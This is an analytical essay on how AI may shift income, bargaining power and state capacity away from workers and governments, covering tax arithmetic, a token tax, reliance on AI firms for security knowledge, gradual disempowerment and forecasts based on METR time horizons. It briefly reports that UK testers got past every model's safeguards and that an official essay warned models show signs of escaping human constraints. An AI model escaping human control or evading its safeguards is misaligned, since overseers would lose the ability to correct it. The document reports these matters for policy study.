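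Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income and owners receive $40, and the government takes 30 percent of wages and 20 percent of profits. It collects $18 + $8 = $26. If $5 then moves from wages to profits, it collects $16.50 + $9 = $25.50. It loses 50 cents, or about 2 percent of its revenue, because each dollar that moves is taxed 10 cents less. In an economy with a national income of $25 trillion, roughly the size of America's, the loss would be $125 billion a year.

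The loss could be larger because multinational companies can transfer ownership of software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report their profits there. The table shows what happens if the government collects less on the extra $5 of profit.

| Tax rate on the extra profit | Revenue per $100 of national income | Loss of revenue | Economic growth needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
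| 20% | $25.50 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | $25.00 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 0% | $24.50 | 5.8% | 6.1% |

If AI makes the economy even a few percent larger, the government could collect as much revenue as before. It might still be short of money if more people needed unemployment benefits.

A much larger shift would be harder to manage. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have a formula for the most that taxes on labor could ever raise:

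maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut taxable work when taxes rise. If ε = 1, the maximum is 37.5 percent of GDP when labor gets 60 percent of income, 35.5 percent when it gets 55 percent, and only about 9 percent when it gets 10 percent. A government could respond to a small fall in the labor share by raising tax rates, but if most income went to capital, it would have to tax something else.

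### A tax on tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) suggests taxing the use of AI. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies often charge by the token. Under the proposal, a company would pay a percentage of each bill to the government of the country where the customer is. The company therefore couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centers, and countries without AI companies would still get some revenue.

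Companies might underreport how many tokens they sold, so the cloud providers that run the models would keep their own count. If that didn't work, the tax office could charge a standard amount for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors could inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably, and the third raises concerns about trade secrets. A business could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. To prevent this, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, which seems elaborate for a sales tax.

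They also discuss several objections to the tax:

- **It could drive innovative companies away.** They would exempt small companies and wait until AI profits were very large.
- **Cheap AI could spread widely and benefit everyone, and a tax would slow this down.** They think the risks of unemployment and inequality matter more than lower prices.
- **The United States or China could block it.** The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. They think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.
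- **A tax on computation would be easier to audit.** They reply that if a model becomes twice as efficient, a tax on computation would fall by half even though the model still replaces as much human work.
- **It would be a bureaucratic nightmare.** They expect the administrative costs to be much smaller than the lost revenue.

Their reply about computation has a problem because they define the token tax as a percentage of the price. If the more efficient model also sells for half the price, the tax falls by half too. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but that isn't the tax they describe.

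The tax would also apply only to final consumption, not to AI that one business sells to another. Economists generally favor this exemption because taxing what businesses buy from each other distorts production. But a bank that replaces its call center with AI is buying a business service. If the exemption covers that service, the tax won't remove the bank's incentive to replace workers, though that incentive is one of the reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing AI. To recover the $125 billion in the example at a 10 percent rate, the government would need $1.25 trillion a year of taxable AI sales.

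A government could instead own part of the AI companies. Zhou (2026) reports in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese commentary, that the US Treasury secretary has pushed leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5 percent of their shares into a government-designated vehicle. Shares would give the government part of the profits without anyone having to count tokens, but they would also give it a financial reason to regulate the companies less strictly.

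### Swimming pools and stolen checks

AI has already helped some governments collect money. In a French trial in 2022, software searched aerial photographs for swimming pools, which raise a home's property tax. It found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover about $1 billion from check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. That is less than 1 percent of the loss in the example above, and older methods might have recovered some of it.

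The evidence on office work is mixed. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant from Microsoft, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same assistant and found no good evidence that the time savings had made its staff more productive.

Software can also make enforcement less fair. In 2023, researchers estimated that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as others, even though it didn't record taxpayers' race. They traced much of the gap to how the agency's software selected people for audits among those who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers.

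### Who knew first about the encryption flaws

Governments used to be well ahead of private researchers in cryptography. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out one of the main methods of modern encryption. The agency kept it secret until 1997, so academics in the United States had to discover it for themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

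US agencies had already announced on December 2 that American companies had made the discoveries. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three agencies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in its own notice. Both statements could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit quickly. People outside the companies and the government couldn't check, because they didn't know which algorithms were affected.

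This is good evidence that a government can depend on AI companies for knowledge about its own security, but weaker evidence that the government has lost control. The companies told it about the problem, its experts could understand it, and a replacement was ready. The federal standards agency had started looking for encryption methods that could withstand future quantum computers in 2016, and published the first standards in 2024. The new weaknesses don't affect those standards. The NSA may have already known about some of the weaknesses, since intelligence agencies don't usually announce such things.

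Other countries are in a weaker position. At a UN summit in Barbados that November, an interviewer asked the prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), she said yes and added that it should be a condition of the sale. A small country that buys AI from abroad can ask for such a condition but may not have the bargaining power to get it.

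### A government laboratory for testing AI

Britain has tried to build its own expertise. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the science department, so that officials wouldn't have to rely on companies' descriptions of their own models. The institute's staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to get around the models' safeguards. By the end of 2025 they had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. They had also found that models could complete about half of the institute's beginner-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

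The companies could have kept such results to themselves, so the public has gained knowledge it might not have had. But the institute still depends on the companies for some of its information. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risks of AI that helps to build its successors. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they used figures from the companies. OpenAI, for example, had valued its AI agents' research work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares, and nobody outside the company could easily have produced that figure.

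The next day, Burnham gave evidence to a committee of Parliament (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies. American states had a similar problem in the 1920s, when their utility commissions couldn't see the accounts of the electric holding companies.

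AI is also creating more work for governments. Burnham told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's cybersecurity agency in November than in the previous six months combined. He thought AI had probably made possible a recent attack on the department that pays pensions and benefits. The latest budget provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defenses, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

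### Would a state still need its citizens?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why governments serve their citizens. Elections are part of the answer, but they think the state's dependence on its citizens may matter even more. A state needs its citizens to work, pay taxes, fight in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. To get educated workers and motivated soldiers, governments have had to provide schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need some cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

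If AI could do most of this work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and it would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. It could also use AI to influence or monitor them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Anyone who tried to keep humans involved would risk losing to competitors who didn't.

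Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could easily fail to notice that they were losing influence over how their country used its wealth if the economy was growing quickly and they were becoming richer. States have always depended on people, so nobody has seen what happens when a state doesn't.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Irwin and colleagues use it, but their claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi government has spent much of its oil money on health care, subsidies and public jobs, while giving citizens little say in government. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but have little influence.

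Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The political scientist Michael Ross argues that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a government's source of income may matter less than the institutions it already has.

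There are other reasons to doubt that citizens lose their rights when the state needs them less. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these states still needed most of their citizens for something. A government that needed nobody's work or cooperation might find it easier to ignore an election, but there is no historical case to test this against.

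*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different part of the argument, the assumption that AI would keep improving while people gradually lost power. Making AI requires chip factories, power grids and investors who trust that contracts will hold. If important institutions decayed badly enough, AI progress might stop too. This would make a gradual loss of power less likely, though a collapse would also be bad. The objection is weaker against the version of the argument in which the economy thrives.

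People could also use AI to defend their own interests, for example to check government accounts or organize voters. Kulveit and colleagues don't think making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough, because competition could still push people out. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Governments still depend heavily on their citizens, so the argument is best understood as a warning about what could happen if AI replaced most human work.

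### What officials said in November 2026

Three prominent official statements about AI appeared within two weeks of one another. The first was Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Qing warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could even threaten human survival. Qing also discussed who gains from AI, but compared countries rather than workers and owners, citing World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries had 87 percent of large AI models and received 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

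It isn't clear how much the essay reveals about Chinese policy. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke most directly about power, saying at the Barbados summit on November 23 that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. He also said AI must reduce inequality. Earlier in 2026, he had told a summit in New Delhi that AI's future couldn't be left to "the whims of a few billionaires" (UN India, 2026).

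But most of what Guterres proposed on November 23 was about safety. He asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing and basic transparency. Better testing could make companies more accountable, but it wouldn't by itself return any of the power he was worried about. His proposed fund to help poorer countries build AI expertise would do more to change who benefits.

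Burnham's evidence to Parliament on November 30 was mainly about control and safety. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and he proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and using AI for good. He said that elected governments should shape AI's future and that AI could help create good jobs, but none of his principles dealt with wages, taxes or how to divide the profits. Parliamentary speeches about AI and work had at least discussed who might lose, though few speakers proposed compensating them.

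## What the earlier delays predict for AI

Warnings came early for electricity, computers and the internet, but the major laws still took decades, so early warnings about AI may not bring early laws. Recognition does appear faster for AI than it was for computers. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UN secretary-general, the British prime minister and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal were all warning about AI, whereas Congress had only just held its first hearings on automation four years after the first commercial computers reached customers.

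The history supports at least three forecasts about how soon people will recognize AI's effects on bargaining power and state capacity. People could notice these effects sooner than they did with the earlier technologies, take about as long, or quickly focus on the wrong effects. A cutoff date between fast and slow would help make these forecasts testable, and the end of 2030, eight years after ChatGPT's release, is a reasonable choice.

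### Faster than before

AI is spreading quickly, and researchers can now look for its effects on workers within months. The 2026 update of the American payroll study of young workers in jobs exposed to AI used data through June of that year. The first influential estimate of electricity's effect on skills came 116 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. Some workers also quickly saw what they could lose from AI. Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, about five months after ChatGPT's release.

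The early start of the debate about AI is a weaker reason to expect a fast response. Wiener warned about computers roughly four decades before anyone published an influential estimate of their effect on pay.

This forecast will be wrong if, at the end of 2030, most specialists still don't agree on an estimate of AI's effect on pay and no major economy has a national law on how employers may use AI to set ordinary employees' pay.

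### As slow as before

Faster technological change doesn't make courts, legislatures and statistical offices work faster. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and six years later both sides were still appealing. The European Union took 34 months to turn its proposal on platform work into a directive, and most member countries then missed the deadline for applying it.

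No reform could eliminate the delay entirely, because researchers need time to pass before they can attribute changes in wages to AI, as they did with computers. AI can speed up research, for example by sorting thousands of speeches, but it can't supply wage data for years that haven't happened yet.

The forecast depends heavily on when one starts counting. The main laws on electric holding companies and online platforms came 53 and 27 years after first commercial use. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the same delays would put the main law on AI between 2049 and 2075. But the delay from the first measurable harm to a law or an influential study was only 11 to 14 years. If AI's harm began around 2024 with the fall in hiring of young people, the same delay would put a response between 2035 and 2038. An accepted measurement or a broad law before the end of 2030 would count against the forecast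 from either starting point.

### Quick, but about the number of jobs

Nobody publishes a monthly figure for workers' bargaining power, as governments do for unemployment, so a decline in it is easy to miss. In the 1960s, American politicians lost interest in automation once unemployment fell. Politicians could lose interest in AI in the same way if total employment holds up, even while pay falls behind output. A loss of state capacity is also easy to miss, because budgets don't show what officials don't know.

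The current debate gives this forecast some support. When members of parliament described AI as a threat to workers, they talked mostly about lost jobs and income, and much less about control over people at work. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on a popular interview podcast made about AI. On employment, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would go to a few people and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. Better evidence could help settle both questions, though a count of jobs can't show who received the gains.

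Some evidence also counts against this forecast. The 2016 White House report on AI recommended strengthening workers' bargaining power, and the EU's directive on platform work deals with how software manages people. If more such laws and inquiries arrived before any large fall in employment, they would show that the forecast was wrong. A collapse in employment would also show this, because the number of jobs would then have been the right thing to watch. For now, this forecast fits what politicians have said and proposed better than the two rival forecasts do.

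### How far AI can move during one inquiry

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached as much as 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

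The table applies this rate to three of the earlier delays. For comparison, it also applies the slower rate METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months.

| Past delay | Length | Doublings at the recent rate | Doublings at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission on automation, from its creation to its report | 18 months | 5 | 2.6 |
| EU directive on platform work, from proposal to adoption | 34 months | 9.4 | 4.9 |
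| Computers, from first sale to congressional hearings | 48 months | 13.3 | 6.9 |

A four-year wait would therefore span about 13 doublings if the recent trend held. That would multiply a 27-hour time horizon by 8,192, to about 221,000 hours, or more than a century of one person's full-time work. At the older rate, seven doublings would give about 3,500 hours, or less than two years of work. Because a small difference in the assumed trend changes the result so much, neither figure is much use as a prediction.

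The calculation is more useful as a warning that evidence about AI can quickly go out of date. The Danish records that showed no effect of chatbots on pay ended in December 2024, when the longest time horizon of any AI system was no more than about an hour. A commission that spent four years on a careful study could describe AI systems that hardly anyone still used.

The estimated doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would mean between about 12 and 15 doublings in four years. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain.

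### What the doublings leave out

Some doublings of an AI time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A longer time horizon also doesn't save a proportional amount of human work. In notes published by METR (2026), one of the researchers who developed the measure explained why. Suppose a project needs ten human interventions of an hour each. A better model might need only five, but if it fails in more complicated ways and each intervention takes two hours, the project still needs ten hours of human work. The researcher also called it "fraught" to speculate about time horizons of months or years, because long projects usually involve working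 with other people and the test tasks don't.

AI performance also varies widely between kinds of work. The same notes report time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a model's abilities to those of a new hire or contractor who knows little about the project, and warns that most jobs are messier than the tests. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's newest tests required models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

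Results from inside AI companies show that the gap between tests and real work can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use AI agents. The agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That suggests a time horizon of two or three hours for this work, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

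In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons at a higher standard, where AI must succeed 80 percent of the time. He estimates that the time horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in practice, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the usual extrapolations would predict. These comparisons are rough, partly because some tasks people give AI at work may be impossible for anyone. But someone who forecasts job losses from the METR trend would need to explain the difference.

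### Companies change more slowly than models

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the models, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Two of the three researchers made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

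If they are right, the 13 doublings matter much less. An inquiry could finish in 2030 and still precede most of the harm, just as an investigator of factory electrification in 1899 would have been early. Kishtainy similarly thinks that productivity gains came faster from computers than from steam and may come even faster from AI, but that companies would still have to reorganize first.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view, whose supporters expect AI to automate the work of improving AI within a few years and soon produce systems far more capable than any person. Such systems could then transform the world very quickly, rather than over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues tested one part of this view by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, and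 Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

The argument about slow organizations is persuasive for productivity, but weaker for bargaining power. A company has to reorganize before AI can do most of its work, but before then its managers can mention AI in a pay negotiation, or leave a vacancy unfilled because they expect to need fewer people next year. Governments can also quickly become dependent on AI companies. When unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used encryption, officials immediately needed information from two companies, even if the rest of the economy was adopting AI slowly.

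### Who has been right about AI so far

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

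Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents produced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

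The comparison may slightly overstate how often AI beats forecasts, because a forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low in April but can't be proved too high until December. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI, and only one of the five settled so far came true. Five predictions are too few to prove much, and prominent predictions tend to be extreme. Both results could be right if most people expect too little of AI and the people who attract the most attention expect too much.

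Todd's most important finding for policy is that most forecasters expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and they were right. Forecasters could badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about its effect on total employment. Governments should therefore be skeptical of claims that a new ability is decades away, and of estimates of job losses based on that ability alone. Todd's comparison doesn't help with bargaining power, which hardly anyone has tried to forecast.

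### The cost of a false alarm

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that Hinton has since admitted his mistake. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their results.

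Rules that protect people from AI can also leave some people worse off. Kapoor and colleagues criticize bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. A ban on AI legal advice protects lawyers' income but may leave people who can't afford a lawyer without advice.

A simple calculation shows how to weigh the two mistakes. Suppose a program for displaced workers would waste $10 billion if AI turned out to be harmless, while waiting would cost workers $40 billion if AI turned out to be harmful. Acting is the better bet when the probability of harm is above

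10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%.

For a ban that would cost $40 billion in lost benefits, the probability has to be above 50 percent. So it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before restricting AI than before helping people who have lost work. The calculation counts a dollar lost by a laid-off worker the same as a dollar lost by a taxpayer, though many people would give the worker's loss more weight.

### Dates to watch

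The next few years should provide some evidence about which forecast is right.

| Milestone | What has happened | What to watch for | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Wiener on bargaining power, 1949; *Gradual Disempowerment* on state capacity, 2025 | A larger share of parliamentary speeches about control at work | End of 2027 |
| Official inquiry | White House report, 2016 | A UN framework on AI that covers pay or tax revenue as well as safety | November 2027 |
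| Official inquiry | White House report, 2016 | An inquiry into AI and pay with the legal power to demand companies' records | End of 2028 |
| Accepted measurement | None | An estimate of AI's effect on pay that economists on both sides of the technology and policy debate use | End of 2030 |
| Binding law | Rules on digital copies of performers and on software that infers workers' emotions | Most EU countries applying the directive on platform work | December 2027 |
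| Binding law | The same narrow rules | A national law on how employers use AI to set pay | End of 2030 |

The UN date comes from the one-year deadline that Secretary-General Guterres proposed in November 2026. If governments agree by then on a framework that covers only safety, that would support the forecast of a quick but misdirected response.

Workers' bargaining power may change before any of these milestones. One sign would be smaller raises for people who change jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta already tracks wage growth separately for Americans who switch jobs and those who stay. If the wage advantage of switching shrank much faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others, workers in those occupations would probably be losing good alternatives, even if few were losing their jobs.

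### Acting before anyone can prove the cause

Collecting data is the cheapest thing a government can do now, and it is useful whichever forecast turns out to be right. Statisticians can't collect survey answers for 2027 after the fact. The US household survey, which was late to include questions about computers at work, could now add regular questions about whether software sets people's pay or monitors their work, and whether they have had another job offer in the past year.

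Governments can also prepare a response before they need to use it. The research organization RAND advises the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop, according to *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic (Clark 2026). RAND is mainly concerned with national advantage and human survival, but some of its advice applies to workers too, such as keeping "break-glass" plans ready for a crisis.

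A threshold rule goes further by putting the response into law in advance. American unemployment insurance already has one. When a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, people who have used up their regular benefits can get extra weeks, and nobody has to show why unemployment rose. The federal program for workers hurt by foreign trade, which stopped accepting new groups in 2022, required officials to decide whether trade had contributed to each group's job losses. Such a test would be much harder to use with AI, since a company that leaves a vacancy unfilled lays off no one who could apply.

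A similar rule for AI could provide "wage insurance", which covers part of the difference in pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Payments could start automatically once pay or hiring in occupations exposed to AI had lagged far enough behind other occupations for a year. Legislators might find this easier to pass now, while few people know whether they will be paying for it or receiving it.

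Whether the rule works depends on the indicator that triggers it. Take the $10 billion program again and suppose the probability of harm is 30 percent. Acting now has an expected cost of $7 billion (0.7 × 10), and never acting costs $12 billion (0.3 × 40). Suppose a good indicator would catch 80 percent of real harms, at a cost of $5 billion for the delay, and give a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The expected cost, in billions, is

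0.3 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40) + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.3.

The rule is then cheaper than acting now. But if the indicator detects only half of real harms and gives false alarms 30 percent of the time, the rule's cost rises to about $8.9 billion, and the government would do better to act now. Total employment could easily be that unreliable, because it rises and falls with the business cycle and doesn't reflect pay cuts when no jobs are lost.

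Thresholds can also help governments get information. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation have to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents, even if nobody has shown that a model caused harm. Computation is easy to measure, but as developers learn to build capable models with less of it, more capable models will fall below the threshold unless regulators keep lowering it.
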